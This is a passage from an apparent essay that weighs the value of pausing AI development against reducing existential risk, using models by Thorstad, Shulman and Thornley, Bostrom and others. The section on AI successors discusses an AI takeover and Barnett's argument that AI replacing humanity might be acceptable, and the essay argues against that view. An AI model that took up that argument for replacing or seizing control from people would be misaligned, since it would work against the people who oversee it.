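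In the model, people spend a share of GDP every year for ten years, and the catastrophe may happen at the end. The risk starts at 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending the equivalent of one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Even if future generations are given no weight, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP. In a third of them it is zero, because the risk is too small or too hard to reduce.

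These percentages appear to be too high. By Jones's own rule of thumb, removing the whole 1% risk would be worth about 12% of income a year for ten years, yet the spending recommended in the model is higher and would remove only a third of the risk. The total cost would be about $134,000 per person. The benefit would be about $25,000, which is a third of 1% of the $7.5 million that the life of someone with 30 years left by then is worth in the model.

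The likely reason is that the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year blocks. Correcting this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so the best amount to spend each year would be 15.8% of GDP at a 10% risk, 8.3% at a 5% risk, and zero at a 1% risk. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and his case for heavy spending still works at those levels.

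The model also treats spending on safety as separate from the pace of AI. Lashkari doubts they can be separated, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development. Spending on a laboratory's safety team need not delay any cures, but enforcing a limit on computing power probably would.

### Whether the case for prevention covers postponement

Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future. They propose measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume these measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

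Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so the measures would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% for ten years reduces that to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive. With a more likely risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost.

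Shulman and Thornley count the full value of every life saved. In one version of their calculation, preventing a catastrophe about a decade away saves Americans 14.6 billion life-years, or about 43 each. Postponing it from year ten to year fifteen would save about 1.7 billion, or 11% as many. That would reduce the $646 billion benefit to about $74 billion, far below the cost. Giving more weight to the earliest of the added years would raise it to at most about $200 billion. Under the more favourable assumptions, the benefit would be about $920 billion, more than twice the cost. So a five-year postponement can pass a standard cost-benefit test, but only if the measures work much better than the cautious estimate assumes.

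Shulman and Thornley expect a policy based on cost-benefit analysis to lower existential risk by almost as much as one that puts future generations first, because the best ways to save lives soon are often also the best ways to prevent extinction. This reasoning does not apply to a postponement, which can save many life-years without making extinction any less likely in the end. A refuge where a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild would have the opposite effect, helping future generations but saving few of the people alive today. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should fund refuges if citizens are willing to pay for them, and calculate that $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion.

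Unlike safety research and better vaccines, a pause also has the cost of delaying the technology's benefits. Shulman and Thornley themselves warn that very cautious regulation of technology might deprive people of cures for diseases, and they include this among the burdens that voters would not accept. At a 3% discount rate and with realistic death rates, a year of pure delay before a launch with a 4% risk loses each person about 0.16 discounted life-years. At $250,000 per life-year, the loss is about $41,000 per American, or $14 trillion in total. If the risk is 20%, the same delay is instead worth about $8,000 per person, and at 50% about $99,000.

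## Counting future people when the risk never ends

The total view counts everyone who might ever live equally, while a government that counts mainly its own citizens leaves out almost all of them. On the total view, a five-year postponement can look trivial compared with the countless generations that extinction would prevent, but only if those generations would otherwise exist. If humanity never reaches a safe state and the hazard rate stays well above zero, humanity eventually dies out under every policy. On the total view, one policy can then be better than another only because of the lives people live before extinction.

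The philosopher Toby Handfield points out in *A good exit* that the alternative to extinction is only later extinction, since even the stars will eventually burn out. He also imagines two species with equally many, equally good lives, one living within a short period and the other spread over a much longer one, and sees no reason to prefer either. If he is right, a longer history is not better in itself, and postponing extinction is valuable only for the life-years it adds.

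If the population stays at 8.3 billion, postponing an immediate catastrophe by five years adds 41.5 billion life-years. People alive today get 39 billion of them, so a short postponement is worth almost as much on a person-affecting view as on the total view. The gap is much wider for a 100-year postponement, which adds 830 billion life-years, of which people alive today get 305 billion.

The two views differ more about the delay of AI's benefits. Someone who dies during a pure delay may miss 1,400 years of life, which is a huge loss on a person-affecting view. On the total view, people born later can live those years instead. If the delay postpones both the benefits and the end of humanity by the same amount, it does not reduce the total.

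### Thorstad's Simple Model

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works out what it is worth to reduce existential risk in a world like this. His Simple Model builds on one that Ord presented in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014) and that Thomas Adamczewski developed, writing as Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*. Every century has the same value v and carries the same risk of extinction r, and a century counts only if humanity survives it. Adding up all future centuries gives:

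expected value of the future = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the expected future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. Their chance of surviving the century rises by f·r. Survival gains them this century, worth v, and the expected future after it, worth v(1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r. The value of the cut is therefore:

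f·r × v/r = f·v

The gain from halving the risk is the same whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20% risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is half a century. Halving a 2% risk adds only one point, but survival is then worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again half a century.

The level of risk does matter if people remove a fixed number of percentage points. One point off a 20% risk is worth five years, and one point off a 2% risk is worth fifty. But one point is a twentieth of the 20% risk and half of the 2% risk, and removing half of a risk is presumably much harder. Ord concluded that "there is no sweet spot" between a high risk, with little future to save, and a low one, with little risk to remove.

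Removing all risk for N centuries guarantees people those N centuries, followed by the same expected future as before. The gain is N·v, which equals the value of postponing the catastrophe by N centuries. Safety research that cuts this century's risk by 5% is worth five years, as is a five-year pause that removes all danger while it lasts. Because the risk never ends, preventing a catastrophe this century only delays it, so every reduction in near-term risk can be valued as a postponement.

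The result depends on later centuries being as dangerous as this one. Cutting this century's risk is worth half as much if later centuries are twice as dangerous, and more if they are safer, especially if the present is a short time of perils before a safe state. The expected future can be long even when extinction is certain. In the earlier example where the risk falls forever but too slowly to prevent extinction, the expected number of centuries before extinction is infinite.

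People can gain more by lowering the risk in every century. If they permanently cut the risk per century, r, by a fraction f, the gain is (f/(1 − f)) × v/r, where v is the value of one century. With a starting risk of 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of a century, and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45 centuries. Thorstad doubts that anything people do today could have such an effect on very distant centuries.

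The same formula applies if people eliminate one danger and others remain. Suppose AI accounts for half of a 20% risk of extinction per century. Making AI permanently safe would lengthen the expected future by five centuries, from four to nine. Most people would call that preventing an AI catastrophe, but the gain is limited because something else eventually kills everyone.

### When later centuries are better

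Thorstad also lets the value of a century rise over time, since life may improve or the population may grow. With linear growth, the Nth century from now is worth N times as much as this one, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f·v/r. With quadratic growth, the Nth century is worth N² times as much, and the same cut is worth f·v(2 − r)/r². The table shows the value of a 10% cut, measured in centuries as good as the present one.

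| Growth in value | 20% risk per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Growth makes risk reduction more valuable, but much less so for someone who thinks the risk is high. Many people who want to make extinction a priority argue that the risk is high, and Thorstad thinks a high risk weakens their case unless it will soon fall. Cubic growth might describe a civilisation spreading through space in all directions at a steady speed, but Thorstad warns that this growth would have to start soon to make much difference.

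If the value of each century grows exponentially, the expected value of the future can be infinite. For example, if each century were worth 25% more than the last, the growth would exactly offset a 20% risk of extinction per century, and every century would add the same expected value. Thorstad considers endless exponential growth implausible. If average income grew by 2.1% a year, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

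Growth also means that a century without risk can be worth more than a century in which everything stands still. With linear growth and a 20% risk per century, removing this century's risk while life keeps improving adds five times the value of the present century, because humanity is more likely to reach the better centuries that follow. A century-long standstill adds the value of the present century only once. A pause limited to dangerous AI could therefore be worth more than a general standstill of the same length.

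*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a stronger version of this argument. Even a civilisation bound to destroy itself after 10,000 years might create enormous value first, perhaps as happy digital minds. Suppose every century after this one would be a million times as valuable as the present one. If the risk were 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 80,000 centuries like ours, while a century-long standstill before the improvement would still add only one. So near-term survival can have astronomical value even without a safe state, but only if life later becomes astronomically better or more abundant.

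### Risk per century and cumulative risk

Estimates of the benefit of reducing extinction risk often multiply a small reduction in risk by the value of an entire, very long future. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that this confuses the risk in one period with the cumulative risk over all periods.

Thorstad takes his example from Bostrom, who supposed that a billion people might live on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives of 100 years each. Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. This is correct if the reduction gives humanity a one-in-100-million chance of surviving the entire billion years. But to have even that chance, humanity would need to lower the risk to about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad's paper has 1.6) and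 keep it there for ten million centuries. Many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, roughly 100,000 times higher.

Taking a millionth of a percentage point off this century's risk alone is worth much less. In the Simple Model with a 20% risk, surviving this century is worth five centuries of human life, or five billion lives at Bostrom's population figure, so the reduction is worth about 50 lives.

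The same mistake would make an AI pause look far more valuable than it is. In the earlier example with a hazard rate of 2% a year, a five-year pause lowers the coming decade's risk from 18.3% to 9.6%. Multiplying the difference by 10¹⁶ lives gives 870 trillion lives saved. But the pause only delays the catastrophe by five years on average. For a billion people, that is five billion life-years, or 50 million lives.

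The second mistake Thorstad identifies is ignoring every danger except the one a policy addresses. His example is Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assume that Earth would otherwise have a population of ten billion for a million years. One of their three methods of estimating the risk gives a cost of between $18 and $50 per life-year saved. If other dangers bring the total risk to 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending lowers only this century's risk, the cost rises again, to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health programmes save a life-year for about $100.

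The third mistake is to assume that the population will stay large. Thorstad cites a projection by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even if nothing kills humanity first. The 650 million children born during a five-year postponement would be 2% or 3% of that total. *Contra Thorstad* replies that even a 1% chance of a vastly larger population would outweigh projections like this one. That seems right about the average number of future people, but a vastly larger population also requires a very long future or very rapid expansion, and a constant high risk makes a very long future almost impossible.

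### Catastrophes with survivors

Someone who holds the total view might still prioritize preventing extinction over preventing any smaller disaster, because its survivors can rebuild. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) tests this assumption with standard population models.

They suppose that governments care only about present lives and already divide their spending so that an extra dollar does equal good against every risk. A donor who cares about all generations should then compare risks by the percentage of all present and future lives that a catastrophe would destroy, divided by the percentage of present lives it would destroy. This ratio is 1 for extinction. If the population recovers after smaller catastrophes, their ratio is below 1, so preventing extinction deserves priority.

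Whether the population recovers after a disaster depends on what determines how many children people have. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. The survivors have more resources each, so they have more children until the population returns to its earlier size. If social norms determine family size instead, the population does not recover. A disaster that kills half of humanity then leaves every later generation half as large as it would have been, and the ratio is 1.

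The third model, by Gary Becker and Robert Barro, includes two opposing effects. Survivors earn higher wages because labour is scarce, so they can afford more children, but they also give up more income when they spend time raising them. In Alexandrie and Eden's version, the population partly recovers from a loss of less than about 13%. After a larger loss, the second effect is stronger, and the lasting loss is proportionally greater than the original. The ratio of lasting to original loss is highest when a disaster kills about 35% of people. Alexandrie and Eden warn against reading much into these exact figures.

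They trust a simpler result more. If a nuclear war killed half the population and destroyed half of all factories, buildings and machines, each survivor would have as much capital as before. Wages would not change, so people would have no economic reason to have more children. The population loss would be permanent in the Becker–Barro model too, and preventing such a war would be as cost-effective as preventing extinction.

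The result also works in reverse. Saving a life with bed nets costs about $5,000, and providing that person with an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. In the Becker–Barro model, doing both makes the population permanently larger by one part in eight billion. If 10²⁴ people will live in the future, spending $100 this way adds 275 billion lives, roughly 1,000 times an earlier estimate for spending on biosecurity. Alexandrie and Eden offer this estimate as an illustration, since it assumes that the same model of fertility holds forever.

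If the world never becomes safe, the result is much less dramatic. With an expected future of four centuries, one permanent extra person adds about 400 life-years, at around $110 per life-year. That is close to the cost per life-year of the best existing health programmes.

Their ratio also treats each size of catastrophe as a separate problem with its own budget. The same laboratory rules might prevent both a mild pandemic and one that kills everyone, which makes it harder to say which risk deserves the money. But the basic lesson still applies to AI. If the future is worth four centuries, an AI disaster that permanently halved the population would remove two centuries of that value. Avoiding a 1% chance of such a disaster would be worth as much as postponing extinction by two years.

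### If present life contains more suffering than welfare

All these results assume that v is positive. If a typical century contains more suffering than welfare, f·v is negative, and both postponement and risk reduction make the total worse. The usual reason for thinking v is negative is how people treat animals. Sittler notes that people killed 65 billion chickens for meat in 2016, most of them from breeds that grow so fast that their bones and legs fail. People also kill about 80 billion farmed fish a year and catch between one and three trillion wild ones. Sittler argues that if this continues, anyone who gives animals significant weight may have to conclude that the survival of civilisation would be an evil.

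Browning and Veit (2025), in *Longtermism and Animals*, complain that almost all writing about the long-term future considers only humans. According to *Longtermism and animals*, a summary of their chapter, as many as 10¹⁵ aquatic vertebrates may be alive today. Even if each counts for very little, together they could outweigh humanity. According to the same summary, many animals, especially on factory farms and possibly in the wild, probably have lives with more suffering than welfare.

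The value of postponing an AI catastrophe also depends on what happens to animals afterwards. The Simple Model sets all value after the catastrophe at zero, which is correct only if AI kills the animals too. If it kills only people, factory farming ends but wild animals live on. Each year of delay is then worth the welfare of people and farmed animals in that year, plus whatever difference people make to the welfare of wild animals.

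That difference could be good or bad. *Should Longtermists Mostly Think About Animals?* argues that most of the value of preventing existential risks comes from either preserving animal life or keeping people around to reduce wild animals' suffering. Sittler thinks that if wild animals have bad lives, civilisation's existence probably helps, unless it spreads wild ecosystems to other planets. If their lives are good, human activity does harm by reducing wildlife. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much can you consistently care about animal welfare?* (2026) treats the loss of wildlife as a harm, using neuron counts to estimate how much each species can feel.

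Whether the total is positive or negative depends heavily on guesses about what animals feel. *Weighing Animal Worth* discusses an estimate in which the growing suffering of livestock outweighs the growing welfare of humanity, so that the world is probably bad and getting worse. If animals counted for a third as much relative to people as that estimate assumes, global welfare would be roughly flat, and with even lower weights it could be positive and rising. *Farmed animals may have positive lives now or in a few decades?* describes a similar sensitivity to guesses about pain. Its author had recently cut the assumed intensity of severe pain to a tenth of its earlier value, and agreed that fairly small changes in such guesses could make farmed animals' lives good on balance. Estimates that depend this much on guesses are a poor basis for wanting humanity to end sooner, but they are also a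 reason not to assume that v is positive.

Survival can be good even if the present is bad, provided the future will be better. Suppose this century is worth −1, every later one would be worth +1, and the risk of catastrophe is 20% per century. Surviving this century is worth 3, which is −1 for the century itself plus an expected 4 for later ones. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is therefore worth +0.06. A ten-year standstill is worth −0.1, because it only prolongs the bad period. Someone who thinks factory farming makes the present bad, but expects it to end, could therefore support safety research and oppose a general standstill.

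Uncertainty about whether the future will be good or bad may itself count against survival. Measures that make a long happy future more likely usually make a long miserable one more likely too, though by less. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that morality requires aversion to risk, and that a risk-averse person with otherwise ordinary beliefs should prefer to hasten extinction. This argument is weaker if the risk never ends. At a risk of 20% per century, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is about one in five billion, so a very long miserable future is extremely unlikely. A risk-averse person could also try to make the future less miserable instead of ending it.

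Even if v is negative, people alive today would usually gain from a postponement. Handfield describes this as a possible tragic conflict, in which people have strong reasons to continue their lives and projects even though the world would be better if humanity ended. Sittler thinks that people who expect a bad future still have good reasons not to cause extinction, since it would violate the wishes of many people they would do better to cooperate with. He suggests a bargain in which they accept humanity's survival and others do more to prevent suffering. For an AI pause, opponents of factory farming might support the added years in return for reforms that would improve those years for animals.

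## Counting future people when a safe state can be reached

If humanity can reach a safe state and stay there for a very long time, an AI catastrophe that comes first takes away everything that would have followed. Postponing that catastrophe by five years still adds five years, but on the total view, even a slight change in the chance of reaching safety can outweigh them.

Bostrom made this comparison in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). His most conservative estimate was that, if people could settle the supercluster of galaxies around our own, each second of delay would lose a hundred trillion potential lives. But the galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny share of the total. Since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than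 ten million years.

*Astronomical waste*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, notes that people now often use the phrase for the value that extinction would destroy, although Bostrom's paper used it for the value lost through delay.

### The added years and the chance of safety

On the total view, the value of a delay has two parts:

value of a delay = v0·T + Δp·V

A delay of T years is worth T × v0 for its own sake, where v0 is the value of a year at today's level. If the delay also changes the chance of reaching a safe state by Δp, that change is worth Δp × V, where V is how much more the future is worth if people reach one. Suppose V equals a million years at today's value. A ten-year delay is then worth ten years for its own sake, and raising the chance of safety by 0.001 percentage points is worth the same. A larger change in either direction matters more than the added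 years.

How small a change can outweigh the added years depends on how long the future would otherwise last.

| What people can expect if they survive the AI transition | Value in years like the present | Change in the chance of survival that equals a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| A 20% risk of extinction per century for ever | 400 | 2.5 percentage points |
| A 0.1% risk per century for ever | about 100,000 | 0.01 |
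| A million safe years | 1 million | 0.001 |
| A billion safe years | 1 billion | 0.000001 |

So the claim that only the final outcome counts is closer to true in some rows than in others. In the first row, a ten-year delay can compete in value with a modest reduction in risk, while in the last row almost any effect on the chance of survival matters far more than the delay.

The first term assumes that a delay also postpones humanity's eventual end. If the end comes on a fixed date instead, a ten-year delay means ten fewer years in the safe state, but the comparison stays about the same. If a year in the safe state is worth a thousand present years, the delay loses the equivalent of 10,000 present years. But V also grows a thousandfold, to a billion, so a change of 0.001 percentage points still balances the loss.

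If nothing else threatens people while they wait, Δp is zero for a pure delay, and the delay is worth only the years it adds, however large V is. But other dangers usually exist. Ord's upper limit for natural risks alone comes to 1 in 10,000 over ten years. If people otherwise have an even chance of reaching safety, this risk could lower that chance by up to 0.005 percentage points. If V is a million years, the loss could be as large as 50 years, five times what a ten-year delay adds. The true natural risk may be much lower, but human-made dangers add to it.

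### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that many civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they have the technology to destroy themselves and have not yet learned to control it. Those that get through become relatively safe. Thorstad builds this idea into a model in *High risk, low reward*. The risk of extinction is r per century for N centuries and then drops to a much lower level, r_l, for good. If each century is worth v, the future that awaits people on the far side is worth v(1 − r_l)/r_l, which Thorstad calls V_SAFE. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth:

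f·v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V_SAFE

The first part comes from the dangerous centuries and cannot exceed v. The second part is the extra chance of getting through them, multiplied by the value of the safe future.

If the risk of catastrophe is 20% in each of the next two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, people have a 64% chance of reaching the safe period, which is worth 999 centuries. Halving this century's risk raises that chance to 72%, a gain worth about 80 centuries. The same reduction would be worth only half a century if the risk stayed at 20% in every later century.

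Adding a risk-free century before the two dangerous ones gives people one extra century and leaves their chance of reaching the safe state at 64%, so the gain is one century. The gain would also be one century if the danger never ended. In that case, the risk-free century would be worth twice as much as halving the risk, but if the danger ends after two centuries, it is worth only an eightieth as much as halving the risk.

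The value of a pause therefore depends heavily on whether it comes before the dangerous period or takes up part of it. Suppose the danger will pass on a fixed date, perhaps because political institutions improve at a rate the pause doesn't affect. A five-year pause that removes all risk then replaces five dangerous years with safe ones. This raises the chance of reaching safety from 64% to 64.7%, which is worth about seven centuries.

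Suppose instead that the dangerous period ends only when people have built safe AI. A five-year pause on AI then extends that period by five years, during which other dangers continue. If those dangers alone come to 10% per century, the chance of reaching safety falls to 63.7%, an expected loss of more than three centuries. The five years of life added by the pause offset very little of that loss.

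The model supports risk reduction only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The table uses Thorstad's formula to calculate the gain, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 10%.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 80 | 41 | 14 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.01% | 800 | 410 | 135 | 15 | 0.5 |

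If the danger lasts fifty centuries, the gain falls back to half a century, the same as in a world that never becomes safe. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first person should do a great deal to survive the weekend, because a long life may follow. The second will almost certainly die within the year whatever happens today, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

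### Whether the danger will pass

Thorstad doubts that the time of perils will end soon enough. People who think extinction risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and later technology will be even more powerful. Something must cut the risk two-hundredfold, from 20% per century to 0.1%, and keep it down.

Humanity might reach a safe state by becoming wiser. Ord hopes that it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity as it matures. Thorstad replies that even complete unity would have a limited effect. If a country with 5% of the world's people began to act for everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect, and so might care twenty times as much about extinction. Patience is also limited, because voters may reject a government much more patient than they are.

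Another route to safety is wealth, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Thorstad criticises Aschenbrenner's 2020 version, in which consumption drives the risk, because the danger from AI and engineered diseases comes from technology. The later version largely meets this objection by having technology drive the risk. His other objections still apply. Safety research can create new dangers. For example, a technique for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards Earth. Governments may also spend too little on safety, since each would rather leave the cost to the others.

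Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for risks of every kind. A few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop an AI capable of taking over Earth. Thorstad accepts that a civilisation spread over many light years might be much harder to destroy, but reaching that point would take many millennia.

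He sets aside the possibility that AI ends the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. This is probably the most important case for a delay of AI, because AI would then be both the main danger and the means of reaching safety.

A constant high risk is a bold assumption too. Our species has existed for about 3,000 centuries, and it could not have survived them if each had carried a 20% risk of extinction. If the risk is high now, it must have risen recently, so it can presumably fall again, though the past doesn't guarantee that it will.

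Richard Yetter Chappell (2025) argues in *Rule high stakes in not out* that the time of perils can matter even if it is unlikely. Even a 1% chance of enormous stakes makes the expected stakes high, unless some equally likely scenario cancels them out. In the example with two dangerous centuries, someone who gives the time of perils a 25% chance should value halving this century's risk at about 20 centuries, forty times as much as someone who rules it out. At 1% credence, the value is only 1.3 centuries, but it would be 800 centuries if the later risk were one in a million per century instead of one in a thousand.

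In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), Thorstad replies that the 1% needs an argument. He invents the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future must listen to Christmas carols for ever, and says he would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most detailed claims about the distant future deserve tiny probabilities, because there are so many competing claims and at most one can be true. The time of perils combines several such claims: the risk is 10% to 20% now, it will fall within a few centuries, the fall will be by a factor of 10,000 or more, and the risk will then stay low for millions of years. Thorstad doesn't think it's obvious that the combination deserves a probability anywhere near 1%.

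He also warns against repeating this move. Assigning a 1% chance each to lasting safety, an enormous population and a decision rule that takes tiny probabilities seriously leaves a combined chance of one in a million. Chappell replied in the comments that his numbers were only illustrations, and that Thorstad's original paper had called the arguments for the time of perils inconclusive but had not shown that its probability was negligible.

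Chappell is right about the arithmetic, and Thorstad is right that the probability needs an argument. But comparing the added years of a delay with its effect on survival requires much less than this debate suggests. If surviving AI has only a 1% chance of leading to a million safe years, survival is still worth about 10,000 expected years, so a change of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of survival is worth as much as a ten-year delay. The added years stop being negligible only if lasting safety is very unlikely or the delay hardly affects survival.

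A reader of Chappell's essay first objected that belief in a long future requires implausible confidence that the risk in each later century will be minute. The reader withdrew the objection after working out that the risk only has to fall in inverse proportion to the number of centuries survived. The earlier example follows this pattern: the risk per century approaches zero, and the expected future is infinite even though extinction is certain.

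### AI successors

These calculations assume that an AI catastrophe leaves nothing of value behind. Barnett disputes this because he thinks AIs that replaced people might build a flourishing civilisation of their own. He compares this to each generation of people dying and being replaced by the next. He still thinks it would be terrible for everyone alive to die, but he regards that as a loss to living people.

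To include his argument in the formula, let a civilisation of AI successors be worth *a* times as much as a lasting human one. Raising the chance of human survival by Δp is then worth Δp·(1 − *a*)·V. If V is a million years, raising it by one percentage point is worth 10,000 years if the successors' civilisation is worthless, 5,000 if it is half as good as ours, and 100 if it is 99% as good. The added years of a ten-year delay matter more than that percentage point only if the two civilisations are within about a thousandth of each other in value. If the successors' civilisation would be twice as good as ours, raising the chance of human survival by one percentage point loses 10,000 years.

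So Barnett's argument changes which final outcome is best and may reduce or reverse the stakes, but it seldom makes the added years decisive.

Several commenters replied that AIs may have no experiences, in which case their civilisation would have no value for a utilitarian. One cited the researcher Nate Soares, who thinks a takeover would most likely lead to a future with little or no conscious experience. Barnett answered that many mainstream theories of consciousness allow for conscious machines, and that economic pressure will give AIs complex preferences. Another commenter argued that an AI that seized control by force would probably be among the worse successors, and that people could design a better one if they took their time.

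Others objected that AIs would not care about what people care about. Barnett replied that this assumes the future should be judged by human values, which is what he is questioning. He thinks nobody knows whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse than ours, so neither delay nor acceleration should be the default. But ignorance does not make the two civilisations equally valuable. If there is an even chance that the AIs would have no experiences, their civilisation would have to be twice as good as ours in the other half of cases to be equally good on average. It might be, since minds that people design could be happier than minds that evolved, but this needs separate evidence.

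Delay also has an advantage while the question is open, because people who stay in control can study machine consciousness and hand over to AI successors later, whereas nobody could undo a takeover. Barnett replies that delay mainly makes AI more likely to serve human interests, which could entrench people in a role that AIs would fill better. That might be a good objection to permanent human control, but it is a much weaker objection to a pause of a few years.

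Another reply is to abandon the total view. A couple who want a baby have a reason to have one instead of buying a robot, even though neither the baby nor the robot would be worse off for never existing. In the same way, living people's wish for humanity to continue gives them a reason to protect it. Barnett doubts that this wish is very strong. He imagines everyone alive choosing between two futures. In the first, they live for 100 years in utopia, die painlessly and leave the world to sentient aliens. In the second, they live for two years in misery, die painfully and are followed by a new human population. He suspects that most people would choose the first. They probably would, but the first future is so much better for them that their choice would show only that the wish has limits.

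### How good a lasting future would be

People might also survive, stay in control and still build a poor future. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research group Forethought, criticises Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule, which is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe when acting for the good of everyone. Suppose that terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the danger, but it would also make society more authoritarian and less diverse, permanently lowering the value of civilisation by 5%. On average, the future would be worth 99% of its full value without the government and 95% with it. Someone following Maxipok would still choose the government.

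Allowing for this adds a third term to the value of a delay:

v0·T + Δp·V + p·ΔV

Here p is the chance of reaching a safe state after the delay, and ΔV is the change in how good that state is. If p is 50% and V is a million years, making the safe state 0.002% better is worth as much as ten added years.

The third term would hardly matter if every future were either close to the best possible or nearly worthless. Bostrom has suggested that this may be roughly true, since civilisations that are good enough might gradually reach the best path. *Beyond Existential Risk* presents an immortal dictator as a counterexample. The dictator might discover what is morally best and not care, or might avoid finding out for fear of being persuaded. Very rich people might spend most of their wealth on moral causes once they had satisfied their own wants, but some might instead build endless temples to a favourite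 god.

Another argument for an all-or-nothing future is that the best use of resources may be more than a thousand times as good as nearly any other use people are likely to make. The evidence is mixed. Some people report experiences so joyful that they would give up years of life for a few more hours of them. But few people would swap ten guaranteed years as good as their best moments for a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible, with ten neutral years otherwise. Even if the best use is that much better, different groups might control different parts of space and use them differently. The future could then achieve any fraction of its potential, depending on how much territory each group held.

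Forethought's article argues that the arrival of advanced AI may settle for a very long time who holds power, what rights digital minds have and who owns the resources of space. It lists postponing these decisions as one way to improve them, for instance through international agreements that limit computing power and give people more time to deliberate. A pause could therefore be very valuable on the total view even if it did not change the chance of survival.

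A pause could also do lasting harm. Enforcing it may require some of the powers that the world government in the example has. Suppose a pause raised the chance of reaching safety from 50% to 51%, but the authority that enforced it never gave up its powers and made the future 5% worse. If V is a million years, the pause would lose about 15,500 years overall.

### Risk aversion and long miserable futures

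A future can be worse than nothing, and some ways of valuing the future give this possibility great weight. Common sense suggests that a hundred billion people living in peace and freedom would be close to the best possible outcome, so filling more planets with happy people would add little. Yet filling more planets with people in agony does seem to keep making things worse. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that on these assumptions, since there are roughly 10²² star systems within reach, survival is bad on average if the chance that someone will fill them all with suffering is more than about one in 10²². The article uses this to show that an upper limit on value cannot support Maxipok.

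Pettigrew's case for hastening extinction relies on aversion to risk and doesn't depend on there being a limit to value. He uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which lets a cautious person give extra weight to the worst outcomes. One of his reasons for caution is that a choice about humanity's survival imposes risks on other people, many of whom are cautious themselves.

A simplified example shows how the theory works. Suppose a surviving humanity has a happy future worth +V with probability q and a miserable one worth −V otherwise, while extinction is worth zero. A cautious person starts from the worst outcome, −V, and adds the possible improvement of 2V, multiplied by q² instead of q:

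value of survival = −V + q²·2V

This is negative if q is below about 71%. The cautious person therefore prefers extinction if the chance of misery is more than about 29%, whereas someone who maximises expected value prefers it only above 50%. If the miserable future is ten times as bad as the happy one is good, the thresholds fall to about 5% and 9%.

Pettigrew presents the result as a challenge to longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a moral priority, and not as a recommendation to end humanity. Longtermists can reject the theory of risk, but they must then explain why caution that seems reasonable when someone chooses for others is unreasonable here.

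His argument applies much more strongly to preventing extinction than to postponing it. Saving humanity from AI makes every long future possible, including the miserable ones, whereas delaying a certain extinction from year ten to year fifteen adds only five years much like the present. A cautious person who thinks those years are good on balance can welcome the delay while doubting that humanity should survive indefinitely.

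Such a person may also have a strong reason to support a delay that improves the lasting future. If the chance of misery is 30%, the formula gives survival a value of −0.02V, slightly worse than extinction. If more time to deliberate lowered that chance to 25%, survival would be worth +0.125V, and the cautious person would want humanity to survive. With V at a million years, the improvement is worth 145,000 years.

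## Choosing between ways of buying time

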